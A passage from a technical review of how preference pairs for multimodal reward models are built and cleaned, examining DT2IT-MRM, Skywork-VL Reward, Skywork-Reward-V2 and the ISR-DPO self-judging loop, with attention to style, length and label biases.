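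Those two versions also differ in how the labels were made, since GPT-4o's answers were labeled better without any check. A third version, which is a fairer comparison, drew answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o, and used a reward model to choose the best and the worst. With this version, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 30% of the prompts. The mixed pool did worse than self-written pairs for all six models, by 2 to 15 points. With 100 prompts per model, the smaller differences are weak evidence individually, but they are all in the same direction.

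Wang and colleagues also tried to clean up mixed data afterwards. They took pairs that set human-chosen answers against a model's own and matched the average lengths, which changed the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. No single one of these features accounted for the difference between the two groups, which is a reason to avoid mixing writers. The average score on five general benchmarks was about the same for every version of the data, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

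Earlier work on image tasks also sampled both answers from one model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had one model answer each prompt several times with different random seeds. An answering model trained on the resulting pairs mentioned absent objects in 10.1% of its image descriptions, compared with 25.7% without single-model sampling. Like the safety experiments, this result concerns DPO, and a separate reward model may respond differently.

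### From one prompt to several pairs

DT2IT-MRM takes prompts from 17 existing datasets covering everyday photographs, charts, documents, science, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a reference answer. For the mug photograph, the question might be "How many mugs are on the counter?" and the reference answer "Two."

The team picks one model at random from a pool of six to answer the question several times. The pool contains GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of InternVL3.5. A high sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random, produces different answers in a similar style. The model might write:

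- A: "There are two red mugs on the counter."
- B: "There are two red mugs on the counter, in front of the kettle."
- C: "There are three red mugs on the counter."

Answer B contains a small error, because the mugs are next to the kettle.

GPT-5.2 then sees the photograph, the question, the reference answer and all three candidates. The prompt tells it to write its own answer first, since the reference may be wrong. It next assigns weights to six criteria: accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. Each candidate gets a whole number from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and its overall score is the weighted average:

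$$S_i = \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_i^m s_i^m$$

Here $s_i^m$ is answer $i$'s score on criterion $m$, and $w_i^m$ is the weight of that score. The weights add up to 1. Suppose GPT-5.2 gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, helpfulness 0.2, completeness and language quality 0.1 each, and creativity and ethics 0.05 each. Answer C gets 2 for accuracy, 3 for helpfulness, 6 for completeness and 9 for language quality. It gets 10 for both creativity and ethics, because the prompt specifies full marks for criteria that do not apply. Its overall score is 4.1.

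After this joint scoring, GPT-5.2 scores each answer again in a separate prompt, without the other candidates. The results might be:

| Answer | Joint score | Separate score |
|---|---|---|
| A: two mugs | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| B: two mugs, kettle misplaced | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| C: three mugs | 4.1 | 5.0 |

A and B each beat C in both scorings, so both pairs enter the dataset. A beats B only when GPT-5.2 scores them together, so the team discards that pair, although it is the one that depends on a fine detail of the photograph. The rule sets no minimum score gap, however, so the team keeps a close pair if both scorings favour the same answer.

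Scoring the answers separately removes the influence of order but adds some noise. If GPT-5.2 sets new weights for each answer, the overall score can change even when the scores on each criterion stay the same. Moving 0.2 of the weight from accuracy to language quality would raise answer C from 4.1 to 5.5, which could easily reverse the ranking of a close pair.

Drawing all the candidates for a prompt from one model also limits the damage from GPT-5.2's own preferences, because its scores cannot favour one model's prose over another's. In VLFeedback, by contrast, GPT-4V scored its own answers alongside those of other models, so its scores could favour its own prose. With one model per prompt, position bias also does less harm, because it can no longer favour one model's style.

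### Answers added from outside

Sampling sometimes yields only good answers or only bad ones, which leaves little to compare. The team therefore adds an answer after the joint scoring. If all candidates score well, the model that wrote them answers again from a noisy version of the image, which usually gives a worse answer in the same style. If all candidates score badly, a randomly chosen proprietary model is shown the reference and writes a better answer.

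That better answer has a different writer from its rivals and will nearly always be the chosen one, so the loss above keeps falling as the bonus for the writer grows. The single-writer pairs in the rest of the dataset don't counteract this. The team varies the proprietary model so that the added answers don't all share one style. But these models are all strong commercial systems and are given the solution, so their answers may still be more direct and confident than the ones they replace.

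Adding answers increased the dataset from 355,000 to 405,000 pairs. At most about 12% of the pairs at that stage have a chosen answer written by a proprietary model, and probably fewer, because the 50,000 new pairs include those made with noisy images. A reward model that sees each pair only once may not learn to favor the proprietary model's style by much. Giving the reference answer to the original model instead would avoid most of the problem. The noisy images can also affect the style of the answers, if the model writes that the picture is unclear.

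Zhang and colleagues used human annotators for the same situation in *MM-RLHF*. When all the candidates were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct answer, and when all were equally good, they put deliberate errors into one. The winning answer is therefore human-written in the first case, and the losing answer is edited text in the second. DT2IT-MRM improves on this when the candidates are all good, but hardly when they are all poor.

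### What the scoring prompt asks for

The prompt tells GPT-5.2 that neither the order of the answers nor their length is a sign of quality. Its criteria can still favor either shorter or longer answers. Language quality includes avoiding "excessive verbosity", but completeness rewards necessary detail. For tasks that call for creativity, GPT-5.2 also considers whether any "additional detailed information beyond the user's question" is reasonable and rich.

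The reference answer should prevent many of the errors that AI annotators make when they neglect the image. GPT-5.2 can reject "three mugs" without the photograph, because the reference gives the number as two. But the reference doesn't mention the kettle, so GPT-5.2 needs the photograph to notice that B puts the mugs in the wrong place. Reference answers in datasets about charts and photographs are often a single word or number, so they help least with the extra details in fuller answers, where these annotators are weakest. Scoring twice does not remove such errors either.

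Zhang and colleagues include no step to balance answer length. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average difference in length was below one word. Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. They report that the answering model they trained with reinforcement learning scored higher without this filter, and point out that GPT-4o, the judge on open-ended benchmarks, tends to overrate long answers. If they are right, a length correction can lower benchmark scores because it works as intended.

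When both answers come from one model, the reward model can no longer use differences in how two models typically write, but it can still use any difference between that model's good and bad answers. Length can be one such difference. For example, the model may write a longer solution to a geometry problem when it gets the problem wrong than when it gets it right, and a reward model could learn to score long solutions lower.

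### Choices between images, turned into sentences

The other 133,000 pairs began as data for training image generators, where a person saw two images made from the same text prompt and picked the better one. For the prompt "two red mugs next to a kettle", for example, one of the images might show three mugs. A multimodal reward model scores text answers, so these choices must be converted before it can learn from them.

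Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, treat each image as the input and the text prompt as the answer. In the notation of *DT2IT-MRM*, with $I_c$ for the chosen image, $I_r$ for the rejected one and $x$ for the text prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(I_c,x) - r(I_r,x)\big)$$

Both sides of the pair have the same answer, "two red mugs next to a kettle", and only the image differs. The reward model learns to score the answer higher when it comes with the better image.

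Zhang and colleagues instead show both images at once, together with the text prompt and an instruction $E$ to compare them. The two answers are verdicts, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(X,y_c) - r(X,y_r)\big), \qquad X = (I_c,I_r,x,E)\ \text{or}\ (I_r,I_c,x,E)$$

where $y_c$ is the correct verdict and $y_r$ the wrong one. The input is now the same on both sides and the text changes, as in an ordinary preference pair. The team shuffles the order of the images, so each verdict is correct about half the time.

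To compare the two forms, the team sampled 50,000 choices from two collections, HPDv2 and EvalMuse, converted them both ways and trained a reward model on each version. These are the accuracies in per cent. The overall figure pools all 6,128 pairs from the three benchmarks:

| Form of the data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Reward | 46.0 | 55.0 | 47.6 | 53.0 |
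| DT2IT-MRM | 56.5 | 65.0 | 59.4 | 63.1 |

Neither form has a text-only shortcut, so the 10-point gain cannot come from closing one. Without the images, a reward model gives the text on both sides of the Omni-Reward form the same score, and it can do no better than guess which verdict is correct in the DT2IT-MRM form. Both forms require the images, as do the pairs of photographs with two and three mugs in the previous section.

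A more likely explanation is that the new form resembles the benchmarks. It teaches the reward model to score a true statement about its input above a false one, and the benchmarks require the same when the model compares two answers about a photograph. Scoring the same words with different pictures may teach it mainly to recognise attractive pictures. The Omni-Reward form did little better than guessing on its own here, but Jin and colleagues use it in a mixture of 317,000 pairs that also includes ordinary answers about images. The comparison doesn't show how much the form matters in that mixture.

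The images in these pairs may also have a style bias. Generators differ in quality and each has its own look, so a reward model can improve its guesses by recognising the better generator. Shuffling the images doesn't prevent this, because each image keeps its generator's look. This shortcut would probably be useless rather than harmful when the model judges text answers about photographs.

Adding the 133,000 image comparisons to the 337,000 single-image pairs raised overall accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%. The largest change was on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, a difference of six pairs out of 170.

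### The effect of each step

The team trained reward models on three versions of the single-image data, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring only | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| With added answers | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| With separate scoring | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |

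The improvement from added answers is small enough that it could be chance. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the benchmark's pairs, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 0.8 points, before counting variation between training runs. Some of the gain might also come from the extra 50,000 pairs.

The improvement from separate scoring is larger, even though it leaves 68,000 fewer pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain it. Suppose that each scoring ranks 85% of the 405,000 pairs correctly. Joint scoring alone then gives about 61,000 wrong labels. The filter discards the 68,000 pairs on which the two scorings disagree. Since both are assumed to be equally accurate, joint scoring is wrong on half of these, and about 27,000 wrong labels remain. The filter therefore removes more than half of the wrong labels and only a tenth of the correct ones.

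Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to less position bias and the removal of unreliable pairs. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because any second round of scoring would remove some random errors. To test whether scoring answers separately has an advantage of its own, one could repeat the joint scoring with the answers in a different order and keep the pairs on which both runs agree.

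Apart from the added answers, all three versions sample their answers from one model per prompt, so the ablation doesn't test this step, which the team introduced to reduce style bias. One could test it by giving the same prompts to a mixture of models, having GPT-5.2 score the answers in the same way, and comparing the resulting reward model with the original.

The reward models did better than GPT-5.2, which labelled their training data. The reward model trained on the final single-image data scores 78.7% on the same benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 had a reference answer when it labelled the training pairs but not when it took the benchmarks, so its labels were better than its unaided judgement.

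### Equal-sized samples of older datasets

The team also compared its single-image data with four older datasets, each time using the same number of pairs. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with the higher one in each comparison in bold:

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 pairs | 51.2 | 75.7 | **94.7** | 71.2 |
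| DT2IT-MRM, 50,000 | **75.9** | **78.0** | 77.1 | **77.5** |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | **77.9** | 71.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM, 83,000 | 76.3 | **79.1** | **76.5** | **78.5** |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | **81.8** | 72.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM, 317,000 | **77.9** | **79.1** | 80.6 | **78.9** |
| MMPR v1.2, 337,000 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 65.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM, 337,000 | **77.7** | **78.8** | **81.2** | **78.7** |

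The older datasets win three times, twice on benchmarks that share a source with the training data. MM-RLHF wins on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which was sampled from it, and RLAIF-V wins on VL-RewardBench, which Li and colleagues built partly from RLAIF-V pairs. VLFeedback's lead on MM-RLHF-RewardBench is two pairs out of 170, too small to be meaningful.

The MM-RLHF result is the paper's best evidence that the style problem is real. A reward model trained on that dataset scores 94.7% on its sister benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have learned to recognise answers from the stronger models, but it could also have learned the annotators' particular standards or been trained on too few examples of the subtle errors in VL-RewardBench. To help decide between these explanations, one could rank the answering models by how often they win in the training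 data, then pick the answer from the higher-ranked model in each pair of the sister benchmark. If this rule scored close to 94.7%, the identity of the answering model would be enough to explain most of the reward model's score.

The new data's lead in overall accuracy comes partly from the weight of Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77% of the pooled pairs. Its questions on knowledge, mathematics and safety resemble the prompts that Zhang and colleagues collected. If the three benchmarks count equally, the lead over MM-RLHF shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.1, and the lead over RLAIF-V from 5.3 to 3.2. The new data's annotator, GPT-5.2, is also much newer than the models that labelled RLAIF-V and VLFeedback, and it had reference answers. Better coverage and better labels could therefore explain the whole advantage, without any contribution from single-model sampling.

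Adding more of the new data made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 78.5% with 83,000 pairs and 78.7% with 337,000. Anyone repeating the construction with one change, such as using answers from more than one model, could therefore use about a quarter as many pairs.

### Tests for the remaining biases

Zhang and colleagues call their data debiased, but they support this with accuracy results, which are weak evidence about bias. They don't report how the finished reward model performs without images, or how it performs on pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

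*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, includes two checks of a kind missing from DT2IT-MRM. It tests whether features of style alone can separate chosen from rejected answers, and whether reward models make the same choices after the answers are paraphrased. Both tests would work on the DT2IT-MRM pairs. Comparing the results for single-writer pairs with those for pairs that include an outside writer's answer would show how much difference in style the added answers reintroduce.

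The text-only test would involve training a second reward model on the single-image pairs without their images, as Li and colleagues did with VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. It should exclude the image comparisons, because they would pull the result towards 50% whatever the other pairs are like. Some success without images would be legitimate, so the result should be compared with that of a text-only model trained on mixed-writer answers to the same prompts. If single-model sampling works, the mixed-writer model should do clearly better than the single-writer one.

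This reward model scores answers one at a time, so image order is the only order that can affect its scores. It might score "Image 1 is better than Image 2" above "Image 2 is better than Image 1" whichever image comes first, and shuffling the training data does not rule this out. Swapping the images in a few hundred held-out comparisons would reveal this bias.

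## DT2IT-MRM: retraining on data the reward model has cleaned

For DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on the 470,000 constructed pairs. Public datasets contained about as many pairs, but many were labeled wrongly, and having a commercial model recheck every pair is expensive. The team instead used their own reward model to find doubtful labels, corrected some of them, and retrained on the cleaned data.

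### How the loop works

The first step takes one public dataset at a time. Several reward models score both answers in each pair, and the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one is the pair's "preference strength". Suppose a pair marks "Three mugs" as better than "Two mugs", and three reward models give "Three mugs" leads of −1.5, −0.9 and 0.3. The strength is −0.7, so on average the models score the rejected answer higher. Among the pairs with negative strength, the team swaps the labels of the half with the lowest values.

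The idea comes from text-only work by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chat answers, each with the pairs in a different order. About 25% of the training pairs had negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Swapping a label near zero is therefore about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, which is a good reason to swap only the lower half.

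In the second step, the team's own reward model scores every pair, including the swapped ones. If the answer now marked as chosen scores higher, the pair stays. To keep the cost down, the team sends only the remaining pairs to the third step, in which several vision-language models compare the two answers, once in each order. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the team discards the pair if the vote is tied.

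The team then adds the cleaned pairs to the existing training set and trains a new reward model. They use that model to clean the merged set, including the original constructed pairs, applying only the second and third steps. They then train another reward model on the result, which completes one round.

Round one adds RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, increasing the training set to 869,000 pairs. Round two adds MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, a collection of people's choices between answers from competing models, for a total of 929,000 pairs.

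The loop can correct a label but doesn't change the answers, so the editing traces in POVID and the style bias in MM-RLHF remain. Zhang and colleagues include both datasets in their training set, although they criticise error-injected data and MM-RLHF for these patterns.

### Results of the two rounds

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The average counts the three benchmarks equally, while the overall figure pools their pairs:

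| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| With uncurated public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| After round one | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| After round two | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

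Adding the public data without curation lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, while adding it after curation raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the constructed pairs alone. However, when the three benchmarks are weighted equally, adding the uncurated data raised the average slightly, and the round-one reward model scored slightly below the uncurated baseline.

The improvement over the constructed pairs comes from the two benchmarks that share sources with the added data. VL-RewardBench, which contains pairs from RLAIF-V and POVID, rose by 3.0 points in the round that added those datasets. MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose by 7.0 points, or 12 pairs, in the round that added MM-RLHF. The team removed overlapping examples, but these tests are still in-distribution, so part of the gain could come from shortcuts. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 79.3% both before and after the loop.

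That unchanged score has two possible explanations, and both probably hold to some extent. The cleaning may have removed the errors that had pulled accuracy down to 74.2%. It may also have made the public labels agree with the first reward model's existing predictions, in which case training on the new pairs would neither improve that model much nor make it worse.

Training on the uncurated data gave the best result on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, 92.9%, compared with 89.4% after round two. The difference is six pairs out of 170 and could be chance. If it is real, a likely cause is that the loop changed some human labels in MM-RLHF, which come from the same annotation effort as the benchmark. Those changes might have lowered the score either by weakening a style shortcut or by replacing sound human judgements.

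### The comparison with BaseReward

BaseReward was the strongest earlier model in the paper's overall ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 2.8 million pairs, about three times as many as DT2IT-MRM uses. The final DT2IT-MRM model also has a newer underlying network, but the team trained a second version on the same network as BaseReward, which makes for a fairer comparison. The last two figures in the middle row follow from its three benchmark scores:

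| Reward model | Network | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 75.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| DT2IT-MRM | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

When both models use the same network, the overall lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.9. Nearly all of that lead comes from Multimodal RewardBench, which has most of the pooled pairs. The two models are practically tied on the other benchmarks, and the lead is about 1.6 points if all benchmarks are weighted equally.

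On Multimodal RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM has its largest leads in safety (96.9% against 81.5%) and general correctness (77.7% against 65.7%). The safety pairs, which are the "unclear" ones that a reward model can get right without the image, account for about a third of DT2IT-MRM's overall lead.

The comparison is weak evidence about the loop, because the reward model trained only on the constructed pairs already scored 79.4% overall. It may also overstate DT2IT-MRM's data efficiency, because about 2 million of BaseReward's pairs come from MMPR, and both teams got poor overall results when they trained on MMPR alone.

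BaseReward scores higher than DT2IT-MRM in all three VL-RewardBench categories, with 68.6% against 63.0% on general requests, 92.2% against 91.3% on hallucination and 81.8% against 76.7% on reasoning. Yet its overall score is lower, 82.2% against 83.5%, which is impossible if both teams sorted the same pairs into the same categories. BaseReward's category scores also don't match its own overall score.

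Sorting the pairs into categories differently could explain this. The category scores of all three BaseReward variants give their published overall scores to within 0.2 points if about 23% of pairs are in the general category, 34.5% in hallucination and 42.5% in reasoning. The same shares also fit R1-Reward's published scores. The benchmark's actual shares are about 15%, 60% and 25%. If the team grouped the pairs differently, the 82.2% could be correct and only the category scores would not be comparable.

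If the category scores are right instead, BaseReward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench would be the 86.1% calculated earlier, which is higher than DT2IT-MRM's. Its overall score would still be 76.0%, because Multimodal RewardBench dominates the total. If the benchmarks were weighted equally, BaseReward and the DT2IT-MRM version on the same network would be almost level, at 83.6% and 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues could not check which numbers are right, because BaseReward's developers have not released the model or all of its training data.

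To test how well the finished DT2IT-MRM model selects answers, the team had three vision-language models each write four answers to every question in three benchmarks, and the reward model picked one. Its selections scored 0.9 to 12.0 points higher than a single answer in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. They also beat the selections of two public reward models, IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward. When the team used each reward model to build DPO data for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DT2IT-MRM's data again gave the best results, raising the score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 78.7 to 84.6.

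These results are more useful than a benchmark ranking, but they don't show how much the loop itself contributed, because the team didn't run the same tests with the first reward model. Language models also grade most of these tests, and they may themselves favour fuller answers.

### How much the changed labels matter

The loop reduced the uncurated set from 942,000 pairs to 929,000, a net loss of about 13,000 pairs, or 1.4%. Removing those pairs alone is unlikely to have raised overall accuracy from 75.5% to 80.5%. Most of that gain probably comes from changed labels, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed or how often the changes were right.

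Results from text-only data allow a rough estimate of the first step's effect. If 25% of the 472,000 public pairs had negative strength, as in HH-RLHF, the team would have swapped half of those, about 59,000. If people agreed with 60% of the swaps, a rate that a text-only study described below found for two ordinary reward models, the swaps would correct about 35,000 labels and make about 24,000 correct labels wrong. The share of wrong labels would fall by only 2.5 percentage points. The later steps could repair some of the bad swaps, but only where the team's own model disagreed with them.

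Swapping labels can still be worthwhile. *RLTHF* (2025) reports reversing the labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Answering models trained with DPO on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The paper warns that wrong human labels tend to carry over into later rounds.

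Training on the final 929,000 pairs with their original labels would test DT2IT-MRM directly, because any difference from 80.5% would be due to the label changes alone. Training once with only the first step's swaps and once with only the third step's new labels would show which kind of change helps.

### When the reward model and the labels share an error

The second step treats agreement between a label and the reward model as a sign that the label is right. This works only if their errors differ. For example, if 200 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and the reward model picks the better answer 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, it agrees with 640 of the 800 correct labels and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Keeping only those 680 pairs reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 6%.

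Now suppose that half of the wrong labels come from a bias that the reward model shares, such as a preference for the fuller answer. It accepts those 100 labels and, to keep the example simple, rejects the other 100 wrong ones. The filter now keeps 740 pairs, 13.5% of them wrong. The table also covers a reward model that shares all of the annotator's errors. The last column assumes that the vision-language models then label every rejected pair perfectly:

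| Wrong labels shared with the reward model | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Share wrong | Share wrong after perfect relabelling of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, independent errors | 680 | 40 | 5.9% | 4% |
| Half | 740 | 100 | 13.5% | 10% |
| All | 840 | 200 | 23.8% | 20% |

Filtering by agreement can't remove a bias that the reward model shares with the data. If the model shares all of the data's errors, filtering makes the data worse, because it removes only correct labels. Relabelling the rejected pairs with vision-language models can't correct the shared errors, because the pairs that contain them are never rejected.

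The 40 wrong labels remaining in the first case have no common pattern, so they mostly add noise. The 100 remaining in the second case all favour the fuller answer. A reward model trained on them learns to favour it too, so the same labels pass the next round of cleaning.

The bias can also spoil correct labels. If the label correctly prefers "Two." to a fluent answer with an invented third mug, a reward model that favours detail will score the second answer higher, so the pair goes to the vision-language models. These often favour detail too, so their majority could replace the correct label with a wrong one.

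Even when the errors are independent, a disagreement doesn't show that the label is wrong. With a share $n$ of wrong labels and a reward model of accuracy $a$,

$$P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{na}{na + (1-n)(1-a)}$$

This is above one half only when $a > 1-n$, that is, when the reward model is more accurate than the labels. In the example both are 80% accurate, so half of the 320 disputed labels are wrong, and swapping them all would fix 160 labels and make 160 correct ones wrong. If only 5% of labels were wrong, the same reward model would be wrong in 83% of the disagreements.

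*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), which deals with models that score individual reasoning steps, takes the opposite view for data with little noise, treating a strong disagreement as more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction. The limit to strong disagreements matters because a model may be much more accurate on the pairs where it is most confident. DT2IT-MRM takes less risk in its third step, which uses other models to check a disputed label before changing it.

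The number of errors that the reward model shares with the public labels is unknown. The first reward model learned largely from labels that GPT-5.2 made with reference answers, while VLFeedback's labels come from GPT-4V and RLAIF-V's from open models, so their errors should overlap only partly. The overlap is probably greater when the team cleans the merged set, because the model has by then trained on the labels it is checking. Random errors can still stand out, as they did in HH-RLHF, but the model can learn a consistent bias from those labels.

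High preference strength doesn't guarantee a good training pair either. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the highest preference strength, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero and the model learned surface patterns. It did worse on held-out pairs than models trained on some of the lower-strength groups.

Tests of noise-resistant training usually cover only the first row of the table. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses a standard protocol that swaps the labels of randomly selected pairs. A harder test of the DT2IT-MRM loop would be to take pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, mark the longer one as chosen in a known share of them, and count how many labels the loop corrects.

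An alternative to agreement is to weight training pairs by how much they help on a separate target dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to human preference data. In principle, using a target set in which fuller answers are often wrong could reduce the weight of labels that the reward model and the annotator both get wrong, but the target set would need reliable labels.

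### Skywork-VL Reward: GPT-4o as filter and writer

The DT2IT-MRM paper contrasts its loop with the earlier Skywork-VL Reward, which it describes as having GPT-4o relabel all the public pairs and then removing the poor ones. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different process. The developers combined three public datasets, removed duplicates, and discarded pairs whose labels were doubtful when compared with GPT-4o's judgement. They trained a temporary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs and used it to score the data. Where the chosen answer scored low, or only slightly above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer.

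This procedure can miss errors that the original labeler and the checker share. The labels in LLaVA-Critic-113k, one of the three datasets, came from GPT-4o, so checking them against GPT-4o can remove its inconsistent verdicts but not its consistent preferences.

The rewriting can also add a style bias, because GPT-4o writes only chosen answers in this step. Rewriting the close pairs makes subtle comparisons easier. Selecting answers by low score is questionable, because Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt.

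The team had 150,000 pairs left after rewriting and added human comparisons of reasoning answers, bringing the total to about 190,000. The model trained on them scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, the best result in the team's comparison at the time. Zhang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 73.9% for it across the three benchmarks. Neither score shows whether GPT-4o's filtering and rewriting helped, because there is no comparison with a version trained on the uncurated data.

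### Skywork-Reward-V2: a loop with human checks

The best evidence on whether such loops need people comes from text-only data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. Fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification.

In each of eight rounds, human annotators labelled some pairs, and language models labelled others using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. For the next round, the team selected unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. This focuses the checking on the kinds of mistakes the reward model makes, including those it shares with the language models, which a filter based only on agreement between models would miss.

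The team also ran the loop without human guidance, using only the reward model and language models. After eight rounds, the average scores on text-only benchmarks were:

| Curation | Doubtful pairs left out | Some pairs added back with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Automatic loop | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Loop with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The automatic loop helped a little, as it did for DT2IT-MRM. Adding pairs with swapped labels gained 4 points with human guidance but almost nothing without it, perhaps because the automatic loop got too many of the swaps wrong.

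A later check on another part of the data supports this. Liu and colleagues had people judge samples of the pairs whose labels different reward models would keep or swap. With two older reward models combined, people agreed with 71% of the labels kept and 60% of the swaps. Each model did about as well alone, as one would expect if the two make many of the same mistakes. With the human-guided reward model and a second one trained only on human-verified pairs, people agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of the swaps.

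People could run the same check on a small scale by judging 300 of DT2IT-MRM's swapped pairs with the images in view. The margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 92%.

The kind of human check also matters. In a separate experiment on the first round, language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points and human curation improved it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples produced a gain of 0.9 points. In another comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. For image tasks, annotators would presumably need time to inspect the image, because quickly reading the two answers gives them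 little information that a text-only model couldn't use.

Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench to test for style bias. Their main 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% when the correct answer had the richer style, 95.0% when the styles matched, and 86.5% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 70.5%, 74.2% and 49.3%. The newer model was much more accurate in all three cases, and its accuracy fell less when the incorrect answer had the richer style.

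Human-guided curation doesn't necessarily remove length bias. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on school mathematics appear, from their names and sizes, to belong to this series, and all three were biased toward short solutions.

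## Self-judged training that makes video answers longer

DT2IT-MRM corrects labels on a fixed set of answers. In a self-judged loop, the answers also change each round, because one model writes them, picks the better of each pair, trains on its own choices and repeats the process. In *ISR-DPO*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop for nine rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. The answers grew longer over training, and some of the added material had no basis in the video.

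The loop follows "self-rewarding", a method Yuan and colleagues introduced for text models in 2024. The model used in round one has already been trained with DPO on an existing set of preference pairs. In each round, the current model writes two different answers to each of 17,000 questions and instructions about videos. It then compares the two answers, picks the better one, and is trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

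### How a small preference compounds

Ahn and colleagues blame two faults in the judge. It relies more on its knowledge of language than on the video, so it can choose a plausible answer over a correct one, and it favours longer answers. With a fixed dataset, these errors enter the labels once, but in the loop they also affect the answers that the judge compares next.

Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 20 words, and the judge picks the longer one in 60% of pairs. The chosen answers are then 4 words longer than the rejected ones on average. DPO makes answers like the chosen ones more probable, so the next round starts with longer answers, and the judge again picks the longer one more often. DPO limits how far a model moves from its reference copy, but the loop replaces that copy with a newer model each round, so the limit applies to the change in each round but not to the total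 change.

If every round makes answers 5% longer, nine rounds multiply their length by $1.05^9$, or about 1.55. An answer of 60 words becomes one of 93. (The ninth model in *ISR-DPO* is eight updates away from the first, which would give 48%.)

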